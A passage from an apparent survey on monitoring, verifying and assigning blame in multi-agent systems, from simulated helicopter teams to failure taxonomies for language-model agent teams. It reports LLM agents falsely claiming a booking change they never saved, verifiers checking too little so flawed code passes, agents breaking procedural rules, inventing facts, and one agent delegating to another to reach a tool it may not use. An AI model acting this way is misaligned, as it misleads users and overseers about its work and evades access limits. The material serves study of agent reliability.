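All these methods treat the language model as a black box. For a small neural network that controls a robot, a proof can cover the network itself. In a common design, each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Each unit therefore has two modes, and once the modes are fixed, the network reduces to linear equations. To prove that two robots with 100 such units each cannot collide within ten steps, a solver must account for 2,000 choices of mode, though it can rule out many combinations at once. Large language models have billions of parameters and more complicated operations, and it is unclear what formula about a model's inputs and outputs would express that its answer is true. AgentVerify, one approach in the survey, avoids these problems by allowing for different outputs from the model and checking the state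 machine around it.

### From plain language to formulas

For each of these checks, someone has to translate a plain-language requirement into a formal rule. A mistake in the translation is easy to miss, because the checker can correctly confirm the wrong formula. The policy that lets approval follow deployment is one example. In another, Allegrini and colleagues describe a property as "always possible to reach a state" where the host agent replies, but their formula, EF response, requires only that some run from the start reaches a reply. A system could satisfy that formula and still get permanently stuck on another run. The correct formula for "always possible" is AG EF response.

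Language models can do the translation, but their output is often well formed and still wrong. The survey's clearest measurements are for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, rather than for temporal logic. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

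For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write syntactically valid formulas more than 90% of the time. But they found no study of open-ended tasks in which models got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Some tools reduce errors by asking the user about ambiguous phrases or by splitting a long requirement into simpler parts, but neither method guarantees a correct formula.

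Wang and colleagues measured a much lower error rate for the conditions in their workflows. They checked all 1,460 by hand and found 36 mistakes, or 2.47%. Most of these conditions describe single steps, which makes the task easier than translating a whole planning problem. Their workflows average about 120 conditions each, so if errors were independent, only about one workflow in 20 would have none. But correcting the mistakes, most of which were overly permissive conditions, did not change any workflow's verdict.

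### Several agents at once

Dantas and colleagues list verifying multi-agent systems as one of ten open problems. Checking each agent separately can miss failures such as collusion, misplaced trust between agents, and errors that spread from one agent to another.

Allegrini and colleagues describe a case of misplaced trust in which agent A has no access to a sensitive tool, so it gives an innocent-sounding task to agent B, which does. Both agents can pass their individual checks, because A never calls the tool and B is allowed to call it. But A has in effect used a tool it should not have access to. To prevent this, a rule has to cover the whole chain of delegation, and the monitor has to record which agent B is acting for.

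Scale is again a problem when checking the whole team together. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may need hundreds. A check can cover more if it leaves out detail. For example, Xia and colleagues verified the messages of a seven-agent team but not their content. In another study in the survey, researchers had a language model assign tasks to several robots and used automata to check the assignments for collisions and tasks in the wrong order.

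Dantas and colleagues also describe two multi-agent systems, one for disaster response and one for monitoring wildfires, whose developers used no formal specifications. The developers instead fixed the order of the steps, restricted the format of the agents' outputs, and tested the systems by running them. Both teams report strong reliability, but such tests cover only the situations they tried.

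## How a simulated helicopter team lost its shared plan

All the checks so far compare what agents do with a written rule or goal. In the 1990s, researchers building simulated helicopter pilots kept running into failures that nobody had thought to write a rule against. The pilots were programs that flew missions in ModSAF, a virtual battlefield for military training. Kaminka and Tambe describe two of these failures in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000).

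In the first case, three pilots flew towards a way-point, a set position on the map, where two attackers were to land and wait while a scout flew ahead to find the enemy. One attacker missed the way-point because its sensor failed, and it flew on with the scout while the other attacker landed. In the second case, all three reached the way-point, and the scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it. One attacker didn't receive the message and stayed behind indefinitely while the other two continued the mission.

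Each pilot acted sensibly given what it believed. A pilot that hasn't noticed the way-point should keep flying, and one that hasn't heard from the scout should keep waiting. None of them detected a problem, because each took the others' silence to mean they were all still acting together. People watching the simulation usually noticed such failures quickly, even without knowing exactly what had happened. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from the pilots and from simulated soccer players. In a preliminary count, over 30% of reported failures involved a breakdown in the relationship between agents.

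### What it takes to hold a goal together

The idea that these teams had failed even though no pilot had broken its own rules comes from a theory of joint intention. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) explains the theory with a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends to do their part only as long as the other does, and both know this. On realising that they don't know where B lives, A could speed away without breaking the agreement. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and leave.

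Levesque and colleagues therefore require more. Two agents jointly hold a goal *p* if:

- they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that each of them wants *p* to become true;
- until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they go on mutually believing that each holds *p* at least as a weak goal.

Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. An agent has a weak goal if it still wants *p*, or if it has privately learned that *p* is achieved or impossible and wants to make this mutually believed. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) also includes the case where the agent has learned that *p* has become irrelevant.

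An agent that learns the goal is closed therefore stops pursuing it but has to let the others know. In the first helicopter failure, the pilots that noticed the way-point knew the shared flight was over, but they moved on without making sure the third pilot knew. In the second, the scout sent a message, but the commitment lasts until the agents mutually believe that the goal is closed, and one unconfirmed message doesn't establish mutual belief.

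It follows that a team can fail without missing its end state. It fails if its members are working on different team plans, or if one of them finds out that a goal is closed and doesn't tell the rest. Tambe reports that one pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that its company was trying to avoid, but didn't inform the others, so the company planned an unnecessary detour. In another mission, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. Conversely, if a team finds that its goal is impossible, tells every member and stops, the mission has failed but the teamwork hasn't. (Researchers have since drawn up longer lists of failure types for teams of language-model agents, which the next case covers.)

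Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that agents can always reach mutual belief, but a pilot with a broken radio may have no way to do so. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* adds that the theory doesn't specify exactly when agents should send messages. Friedenberg (2023) argues in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* that joint behaviour doesn't require full mutual belief. Because agents need not act at the same moment, it is enough to meet a weaker condition based on what each agent believes when it carries out its own part. The stranded attacker doesn't meet this condition either, because it never learned that its part had begun.

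### Reading a plan from behaviour

Kaminka and Tambe have the agents watch each other, which they call socially attentive monitoring. Constant radio contact would not have solved the problem, because it would have been too risky in hostile territory and in some cases the radio had broken.

The monitoring agent has a library of plans arranged as a tree. Near the top are team plans, which all members must follow together. Below them are individual plans, such as how an agent flies in formation. The agent then does the following:

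1. It observes each teammate and marks every plan that fits the teammate's behaviour.
2. It picks one of these plans for each teammate, which gives a hypothesis about the whole team.
3. It compares the agents' plans, starting at the top of the tree.
4. If two agents are on different team plans, it reports a failure. If it reaches the individual plans without finding a difference, it reports none, because individual plans may differ.

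The helicopter pilots have four team plans at the level that matters here:

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the way-point | fly | flies |
| Wait at the way-point | stay put | flies ahead |
| Halt on orders from headquarters | stay put | stays put |
| Join the scout | fly | stays put |

In the first failure, the attacker that flew on can see that the other attacker has landed. Landing doesn't fit "fly to the way-point", so the two must be on different plans.

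The monitor can also infer why. An agent still following a plan presumably believes that the conditions for ending it haven't been met, and an agent that has just started a plan presumably believes that the conditions for starting it have been met. So the flying attacker believes that the team hasn't reached the way-point, and the one on the ground believes that it has. The flying attacker can then adopt its teammate's belief or negotiate about it.

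### Missed failures or false alarms

Behaviour often fits more than one plan. Suppose all three pilots have noticed the way-point and one attacker is monitoring the others. The other attacker is on the ground, so it may be waiting or halting. The scout is flying, so it may be scouting ahead or still heading for the way-point. These possibilities combine into four hypotheses about the team, and in only one is everyone following the same plan.

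Kaminka and Tambe rank hypotheses by coherence, which is the number of agents divided by the number of different plans. If all three pilots share a plan, the coherence is 3, and if each has its own, it is 1. A monitor that picks the most coherent hypothesis never raises a false alarm, as long as its list of possible plans includes the true one. When the agents agree, the true hypothesis has the highest possible coherence, so the monitor picks either that one or another in which they all agree.

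But this monitor can miss failures. If both attackers overlook the way-point and the scout doesn't, the scout flies ahead as it would in formation, so an attacker sees nothing wrong. A monitor that picks the least coherent hypothesis catches every disagreement but also reports some that don't exist.

No ranking can avoid this. Suppose a teammate behaves identically under plans P and Q, and the monitor is following P. The monitor has the same two hypotheses whichever plan the teammate is following, so a fixed rule for choosing between them always picks the same one and is wrong in one of the two cases.

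Kaminka and Tambe tested all eight combinations of pilots noticing or missing the way-point. In six, the pilots ended up on different plans.

| Who monitors | Hypothesis chosen | Disagreements found, out of 6 | False alarms in the other 2 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | most coherent | 4 | 0 |
| One attacker | least coherent | 6 | 2 |
| Scout | most coherent | 6 | 0 |
| All three | most coherent | 6 | 0 |

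An attacker can also consider both extremes. If both lead to the same verdict, that verdict is correct. In these tests, the verdicts differed in four of the eight cases. The attacker would then have to check by other means, such as a radio message.

The scout did well on its own because the attackers visibly change their behaviour at the way-point. It would do worse in other situations. Suppose headquarters orders the waiting team to halt and only the scout misses the order. The scout sees two stationary attackers, which is what it expects during the wait. But the attackers see the scout still flying when it should have stopped.

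This is why distributed monitoring can succeed where a single monitor can't. Kaminka and Tambe call an agent a key agent for two plans if its behaviour under one is always distinguishable from its behaviour under the other. They prove that if every pair of team plans has a key agent and all members watch the key agents, picking the most coherent hypothesis produces no false alarms, and every disagreement is noticed by at least one member. The proof needs only one key agent per pair, so in a company with many attackers, everyone could watch the scout and a single attacker.

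The guarantee holds only if every member can see the key agents, which Kaminka and Tambe acknowledge is a strong requirement. It also covers only teams without sub-teams that follow their own plans.

Monitoring also worked for the lost radio message. It detected every disagreement in the five possible variants of that failure, whichever pilot was the monitor. Diagnosis was less reliable. When neither attacker reacted to the scout's message, the scout detected a disagreement but wrongly guessed that headquarters had ordered them to halt.

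Brief disagreements are normal when a team changes plans, because some members switch before others. Kaminka and Tambe measured how long these disagreements lasted in two of their own simulated soccer teams, from 1997 and 1998, using logs that recorded each player's plan. In games of 6,000 time steps, groups of three players in the 1997 team took on average 33 to 58 steps to agree again without communication and 6 to 7 with it. The 1998 players, who were better at observing the field, took about 13 steps without communication and 4 with it.

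Communication also improved the average result against a fixed opponent, by about 1.0 goal for the 1997 team and 0.6 for the 1998 team. Only the 1997 team's improvement was statistically significant, and Kaminka and Tambe conclude that the 1998 team copes better than the 1997 team without communication. The times to agreement support this, but the scores are weak evidence because the two improvements were similar in size.

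### Finding the beliefs behind a disagreement

Inferring beliefs from behaviour fails when the monitor picks the wrong hypothesis. Kalech and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, therefore let the agents communicate once they have detected a disagreement. This process, called social diagnosis, produces a set of conflicting beliefs that accounts for the disagreement, such as "the scout believes that the team hasn't found the way-point, and attacker 1 believes that it has".

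The diagnosing agent can learn its teammates' beliefs in two ways. In reporting, every agent sends the beliefs relevant to its own current plan to the diagnosing agent. In querying, the diagnosing agent first works out which beliefs would fit each teammate's behaviour and asks only about those that remain uncertain, starting with the question expected to rule out the most possibilities.

The number of questions needed for a diagnosis depends on which agent asks them. Suppose the attackers have landed but the scout is still flying towards the way-point. An attacker has to ask the scout one question, because flying fits two plans, but the scout doesn't have to ask anything, because in this example landing fits only one. If all agents can observe the same behaviour, each can work out which of them would need to ask the fewest questions, so they can agree on a diagnosing agent without exchanging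 messages.

Kalech and Kaminka compared six methods on simulated helicopter teams of 2 to 36 agents, with about 33,000 tests per method. In the 20-agent case shown in the table, eight attackers noticed the way-point and the other twelve agents didn't.

| Who diagnoses | How they learn the others' beliefs | Messages about beliefs | Longest computing time for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent | reporting | 912 | 2 ms |
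| Every agent that detected the disagreement | querying | 608 | 23 ms |
| One agent chosen in advance | reporting | 46 | 2 ms |
| One agent chosen in advance | querying | 31 | 25 ms |
| The agent needing the fewest questions | reporting | 46 | 21 ms |
| The agent needing the fewest questions | querying | 30 | 25 ms |

Having a single agent do the diagnosis saves the most messages. The worst-case number of messages then grows in proportion to the size of the team, rather than with the square of its size as it does when every agent diagnoses. Querying saves some more messages but requires more computation, which can grow exponentially with the number of beliefs.

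These figures leave out the messages that announce the failure. In this case, every method except the second, which needs none, used 380 of them, though Kalech and Kaminka call their effect negligible. With these included, the method that uses the fewest messages takes 410 and the second takes 608, so the advantage of a single diagnosing agent is much smaller than it appears in the table. Broadcasting the announcement would reduce the number of extra messages.

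For larger teams, *Coordination diagnostic algorithms for teams of situated agents* (2011) proposes finding beliefs that may conflict through a quick but less accurate reading of behaviour, and diagnosing only a few representative agents.

Social diagnosis identifies which beliefs differ, but not which of them is true. In the 20-agent case, a majority vote would have favoured the twelve agents that missed the way-point. Kalech and Kaminka leave the agents to resolve the conflict, for example by negotiating. A diagnosis also does not measure each agent's degree of responsibility, which is the subject of the roadworks case.

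### Teams that agree and are still wrong

Two of the eight way-point cases count as free of disagreement: the one where everything works, and the one where all three pilots miss the way-point and fly on together. In the second case, a monitor that looks for disagreement correctly reports nothing. It also correctly reports nothing if the scout never finds the enemy, because the scout keeps searching and the attackers keep waiting under the same plan. Tambe describes a whole company that ran out of ammunition and failed to infer that its mission could not continue.

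A team can also agree on a shared plan while one member fails to do its part. One pilot didn't process its mission statement properly and hovered over the base while the others left. The pilot detected the problem by comparing its flying with that of a teammate in the same role. This comparison is less dependable because a difference isn't always a fault, and a designer has to decide for each task how similar two agents' behaviour should be.

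Sometimes agents fail by following the same plan at the same time, as when helicopters are supposed to take turns shooting and two shoot at once. The monitor then checks for matching plans instead of differing ones, which reverses the effects of the two ways of choosing a hypothesis. Choosing the least coherent hypothesis avoids false alarms, and choosing the most coherent one avoids missed failures.

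To detect a mistake that the whole team shares, someone has to check the team's progress against the goal, for example with a time limit on reaching the way-point. That check also needs information that doesn't depend on the sensors that misled the team. Kaminka and Tambe cite experiments by Parker on keeping robots in formation, in which the most fault-tolerant strategy was for the robots to monitor both each other and their progress towards the goal.

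## How teams of language-model agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected failures much as Kaminka and Tambe did, but on a larger scale and from teams of language-model agents. They gathered 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems and counted a run as a failure if it didn't achieve its intended task. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the systems worked on different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

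| System | How the team works | Tasks | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Two agents discuss a problem, and one can run code | Maths and exam questions | 597 |
| MetaGPT | Software-company roles work as an assembly line | Small programs | 430 |
| ChatDev | Pairs of company roles talk through each phase | Small programs | 330 |
| Magentic-One | One agent directs the others | Web and file tasks | 195 |
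| HyperAgent | A planner directs specialists | Bugs in real software | 30 |
| AppWorld | A supervisor directs one agent per app | Tasks across simulated apps | 30 |
| OpenManus | Agents work in a hierarchy | Small programs | 30 |

The published list of traces adds up to only 1,542. It omits 100 runs with the model CodeLlama that the results include in the MetaGPT row. AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supplied 83% of the traces, so the overall figures mostly describe short questions and small programs. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

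### How the categories came about

Six experts first read 150 traces from five of the systems. They noted whatever went wrong, without a preset list of failures, until further traces showed no new kinds of failure. This took each of them over 20 hours, because a trace averages more than 15,000 lines.

Three annotators then independently labelled five traces per round, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop the definitions. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups.

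OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. It matched the experts on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94% overstates how well it did, because most failure modes are absent from most traces and agreeing that a mode is absent counts as a match. About one in six of its labels was wrong, and it missed nearly a quarter of the experts' labels.

### One trace from each group

**System design.** An AG2 team received a maths problem about ribbon and gift bows that left out the necessary numbers. The assistant correctly replied that the problem could not be solved without them. The other agent kept telling it to continue solving, and the assistant kept repeating its reply. The original instructions gave the agents no way to report a problem as unsolvable. Cemri and colleagues class this as not recognising when to stop.

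**Misalignment between agents.** In AppWorld, a supervisor agent needed to log in to a phone app. The agent in charge of the app knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, and the task failed as a result. The theory of joint intention wouldn't have helped, because it requires agents to announce that a goal is closed but not to share everything that might be useful.

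**Checking the result.** A MetaGPT team wrote a chess program whose rules for legal moves covered only pawns. For each of the other pieces, the team tested only that the program accepted one legal move, so a program that allowed every move would pass those tests.

### Which failures break a stated rule

Cemri and colleagues don't sort the modes by whether anyone had stated a rule against them, but their definitions make it possible.

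| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels | Breaks something stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% | yes |
| Design | Disobeys its role | 1.5% | yes |
| Design | Repeats steps | 15.7% | usually not |
| Design | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | usually not |
| Design | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | depends |
| Misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | usually not |
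| Misalignment | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | depends |
| Misalignment | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | yes |
| Misalignment | Withholds information | 0.85% | usually not |
| Misalignment | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | usually not |
| Misalignment | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | usually not |
| Checking | Stops too early | 6.2% | depends |
| Checking | Checks nothing or too little | 8.2% | depends |
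| Checking | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | depends |

The groups account for 44%, 32% and 24% of the labels. These are not shares of runs, since one run can have several labels. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which come from an earlier, smaller set of traces.

Only about a fifth of the labels describe failures that, by definition, break a stated rule. Over a third describe behaviour that developers rarely think to forbid, such as repeating a finished step. Whether the rest break a stated rule depends on the system. Many verifier agents did break one, because they were told to check thoroughly but only tested whether the code compiled or contained leftover TODO comments. The original AG2 pair had no separate verifier to give that instruction to. A monitor that enforces only the existing rules would therefore miss many of these failures, although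 a developer could easily add some rules, such as a limit on repeated steps.

Cemri and colleagues don't claim that MAST's list of failure modes is complete. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled on a midpoint to reach agreement, a failure that fits no single mode well. A MAST label describes what went wrong but not which agent and step were responsible. The tools in a later case are meant to identify those.

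### When a run counts as failed

The same failure modes also appear in runs that succeed. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of two systems. Their percentages imply 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev, and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT. Successful runs averaged about 1.0 failure modes and failed runs about 1.3, so the number of modes is a poor predictor of whether a run succeeds. Withholding information occurred in only one run of each system, and both runs failed. Cemri and colleagues conclude that it is close to fatal, but two runs are too few to tell.

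Whether a run failed can also depend on what the evaluator looks at. Microsoft gives the example of a customer who asks a travel agent program to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty. Suppose there is also a rule that the customer must confirm any change before the agent saves it. Three versions of the run then get three different sets of verdicts:

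| What happens | Final reply | Booking record | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports the change but never saves it | passes | fails | passes |
| The agent saves the change without asking for confirmation | passes | passes | fails |
| The agent saves the change after confirmation, but the run ends before a second agent checks it and replies | fails | passes | passes |

The evaluator tests the outcome, an "eventually" goal, by checking the booking record at the end of the trace. The confirmation rule is an "always" condition on the procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs like the second, which reach the right final state but break a mandatory constraint.

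Agents can break procedural rules very often in runs that get full marks for their outcome. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined such runs in customer service. In 128 of 140 runs with a Claude model, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbid. This breach does little harm, so a count of broken rules is not very useful without a measure of how serious each one is.

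A low score can also hide runs that never produced an answer. In an unusually bad case, *MASLab* (2025) tested a system called AgentVerse on a set of maths problems using a small Qwen model. Formatting errors that left no final answer made up 57% of the failures, and wrong answers made up the other 43%. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that wrong runs often finish without any error signal, and that language-model judges given the same response and the correct answer can disagree about the type of failure.

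### Changing the prompts and the team

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on AG2 and ChatDev without changing the underlying model. For AG2, they wrote a clearer prompt that asked for a verification step and explained what to do when a problem lacks data. Separately, they replaced AG2's two agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and allowed only the verifier to end the conversation.

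In ChatDev, the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed. The new prompts allowed only the superior agent to end a discussion and told the testers to look for edge cases. Under the new team structure, the work went through repeated rounds until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review or the maximum number of rounds was reached.

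| Success rate | AG2, maths, GPT-4 | AG2, maths, GPT-4o | ChatDev, small programs | ChatDev, short functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 89.75% | 89.00% | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New structure | 85.50% | 88.83% | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The new structure produced a statistically significant gain for AG2 with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4, so the value of a repair depends on the model. ChatDev's largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, comes from a test of only 32 programs. The original team completed 8 of them, the team with new prompts completed 11, and the restructured team completed 13. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such repairs help but aren't enough.

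### Giving each agent a contract

In October 2025, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, proposed a more systematic repair called SEMAP, which borrows three ideas from software engineering:

- **Contracts.** Each agent has a role name, a set of inputs it needs before it starts and a set of outputs it must deliver. A reviewer might need code and have to deliver a review log.
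- **Structured messages.** Each message names its sender and receiver and contains only items of declared types, such as code or a reviewer's comment.
- **A life cycle.** The task moves through fixed stages, such as implementing, reviewing and completed. The result of a check determines the next stage, so a failed review can send the code back to the programmer.

They compared SEMAP with teams built on MetaGPT, using two models. A third model, GPT-4o, counted the failures with the MAST procedure.

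| Task | GPT-4.1-nano: failures before and after | DeepSeek-V3: failures before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 256 → 92 (−64.1%) | 112 → 34 (−69.6%) |
| Writing complete small programs | 103 → 90 (−12.6%) | 67 → 29 (−56.7%) |
| Finding security flaws in C/C++ | 78 → 56 (−28.2%) | 48 → 44 (−8.3%) |
| Finding security flaws in Python | 38 → 20 (−47.4%) | 55 → 46 (−16.4%) |

The number of failures fell in every comparison, but by very different amounts. The figures count the judge's labels, not unfinished tasks, and Mao and colleagues don't report how many more tasks the teams completed. SEMAP also changes how the logs look, which might itself affect the judge's labels. Mao and colleagues tested the three ideas only in combination, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the contracts.

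This kind of contract requires a review log, but the review can still be careless. The chess team could have met such a contract by delivering its inadequate tests. *Agent Contracts* (2026) also requires an agent to reach a set quality standard within a budget, and a violation stops the agent automatically. Someone still has to find a reliable way to measure quality.

### Design or model ability

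Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove these failures, and argue that many come from how developers organise the team rather than from the limits of individual agents. Their repairs support the claim that team design causes some failures, since the same model did better in a better-designed team. The repairs don't show that design causes *most* failures, because the restructured ChatDev team still failed on 19 of 32 programs.

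Their own data even point the other way. They ran two of the systems with two open models, 100 times for each combination. The average number of failure modes per run was:

| Team | CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| MetaGPT | 5.8 | 2.1 |

Switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT removes about 27% of the failures with either model, while switching from CodeLlama to Qwen removes about 63% with either team. CodeLlama is a very weak model, so the choice between two good models would probably have a smaller effect. For some failure modes, the team's design matters more than the model. With Qwen, the agents didn't recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs, compared with 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs.

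Several of the MAST researchers later worked with IBM to apply the taxonomy to newer models. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent's design stayed the same and only the model changed:

| Model | Average share of root causes found | Failure modes per failed run |
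|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Ability clearly made a large difference here. The study also casts doubt on the name of MAST's second group of failures, misalignment between agents. It tested a single agent, yet in 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs the agent acted against its own reasoning, which MAST places in that group. This failure mode and drifting away from the task make up almost two thirds of the group's labels in the original data, and neither needs a second agent.

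*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance agents lose when they have to coordinate. It used 32 tasks that one agent can usually solve alone, split the information for each between two copies of the same model, and let them talk. Among the 11 models tested, the success rates of the weakest models fell by about half compared with working alone. Stronger models lost less, but even the best lost some. In failed runs, the agents often invented facts, didn't ask their partner for missing facts, didn't combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without recomputing it. Instructing the agents to avoid these four habits recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, so part of the loss came from how they communicated rather than from an inability to solve the tasks.

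Training agents to collaborate has had a smaller effect so far. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), this training reduced the share of conversations with coordination failures from 67.8% to 62.0% in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

*OrchestraBench* (2026) planted MAST-style faults in a chain of calculations and tested three Claude models of different strengths: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. All three always recovered from tool errors but never from misleading material in their context or from acting too early. The planted fault stayed in place when the agent tried again, so the test provides little evidence about how often stronger models would make such mistakes themselves.

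If the team's organisation is at fault, a single agent running on the same model should do better. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested this in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. The team had one agent to plan and talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on policy. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and task and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it trailed by 28 percentage points on average. When there was no limit on how much text the agents could generate, the team at best matched the single agent, and to do so it generated 5.5 times as much text as the single agent typically did.

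Yang and Shi disclose that the team had a serious design fault. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the tools, and the database agent departed from the wording of about three quarters of the orders for changes it received. The experiment therefore shows how much a badly organised team can lose with a capable model, but a team without this fault might have lost less.

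## Who is responsible when a roadworks plan fails

We can know how a team failed without knowing which members were responsible, or to what degree. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) shows how to calculate this. In its main example, one contractor lays cables for traffic signals and another then surfaces the road over them. Both tasks are necessary to achieve the goal. If the road isn't ready in time, the client may want to know which contractor to replace, penalise or stop trusting.

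### Causes, responsibility and blame

The method describes a plan with structural equations, which specify how the value of each variable depends on others. Leaving out the order of the tasks for now, let C be 1 if the cable layer does its task and 0 if not, and let S be the same for the surfacer. The plan succeeds if both do their tasks:

Done = C ∧ S

A traditional legal test asks whether the outcome would have happened but for a particular act. Applied to one contractor at a time, the test breaks down when both stay away, because each can truthfully claim that the road would have been unfinished anyway. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) therefore allows several events to form one cause. In a model M with circumstances u, the events X = x are an actual cause of an outcome φ if they meet three conditions (⊨ means that the statement on its right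 is true in the model on its left):

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| AC1 | The events and the outcome both happened | (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ |
| AC2ᵐ | Changing X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables W held at their actual values w | (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some x′ and W |
| AC3 | The cause contains nothing unnecessary | No proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2ᵐ |

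**Only the cables are missing (C = 0, S = 1).** Setting C to 1 would have completed the plan, so C = 0 is a cause. AC3 excludes the surfacer's work from the cause because changing C alone is enough.

**Both tasks are missing (C = 0, S = 0).** Setting both C and S to 1 makes the plan succeed, but setting only one does not, so the two omissions together are the cause and each is part of it. Neither would count as a decisive error, since correcting it alone would not have made the plan succeed.

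In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern introduced a measure of how critical each part of a cause is. In the version that Alechina and colleagues use, an event that is part of no cause has degree of responsibility 0. Otherwise its degree is 1/k, where k is the smallest total number of variables that X and W can have, across all causes that include the event. If only the cables are missing, the cable layer's omission has degree 1, but if both tasks are missing, each omission has degree 1/2.

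The same rule applies to votes. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. Halpern calculates in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that each supporter's degree is 1/6 after an 11–0 win and 1/501 after a 1001–0 win.

The degrees of responsibility do not have a fixed total. *AUDITA* (2026), which applies them to incidents involving autonomous agents, makes the same point. In the 6–5 vote the degrees add up to 6. When the roadworks fail they add up to 1, but only because every task is necessary. If the roadworks succeed, each contractor has degree 1 for the success, since either could have prevented it.

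In this theory, an agent's blame is its expected degree of responsibility when someone is unsure what happened. Suppose an auditor has the cable layer's records, which show no work, but doesn't have the surfacer's records. The auditor assigns a probability of 0.6 that the road was surfaced and 0.4 that neither task was done.

| Contractor | Responsibility if only the cables are missing | Responsibility if both tasks are missing | Blame |
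|---|---|---|---|
| Cable layer | 1 | 1/2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8 |
| Surfacer | 0 | 1/2 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 |

Blame depends on whose uncertainty goes into the calculation. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* has an example in which ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10 given what they knew. Alechina and colleagues instead use an outside observer's knowledge, here the auditor's. If the auditor later finds a photograph of the finished surface, the surfacer's blame falls to 0, although the surfacer's conduct has not changed.

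### Larger plans

A plan with many tasks needs more variables. For each task *t*, Alechina and colleagues use:

- in(*t*): the agent assigned to the task intends to do it.
- en(*t*): the task is enabled, meaning that its preconditions hold.
- pf(*t*): the agent performs the task.

The equation for performing a task is pf(*t*) = en(*t*) ∧ in(*t*). A task is enabled, en(*t*), if other agents have performed the earlier tasks it depends on and nothing has undone their effects. If any of several combinations of earlier tasks would be enough, the equation joins them with "or". Another kind of variable, nc, is 1 if no task has spoiled a precondition at the wrong time. In the roadworks plan, nc is 0 if the surfacer covers the road before the cables are in.

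Separating "enabled" from "intends" distinguishes an agent that could have acted but didn't from one that couldn't act. Alechina and colleagues add a preparatory task to the plan, which must be done before anyone can lay cables, and assign it to the surfacer. They don't name the task, but it could be digging a trench. Suppose nobody does any of the three tasks. The cable layer then has no trench to work in, so its inactivity doesn't show whether it would have done its job.

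| Would the cable layer have done its job? | Cable layer's responsibility | Surfacer's responsibility |
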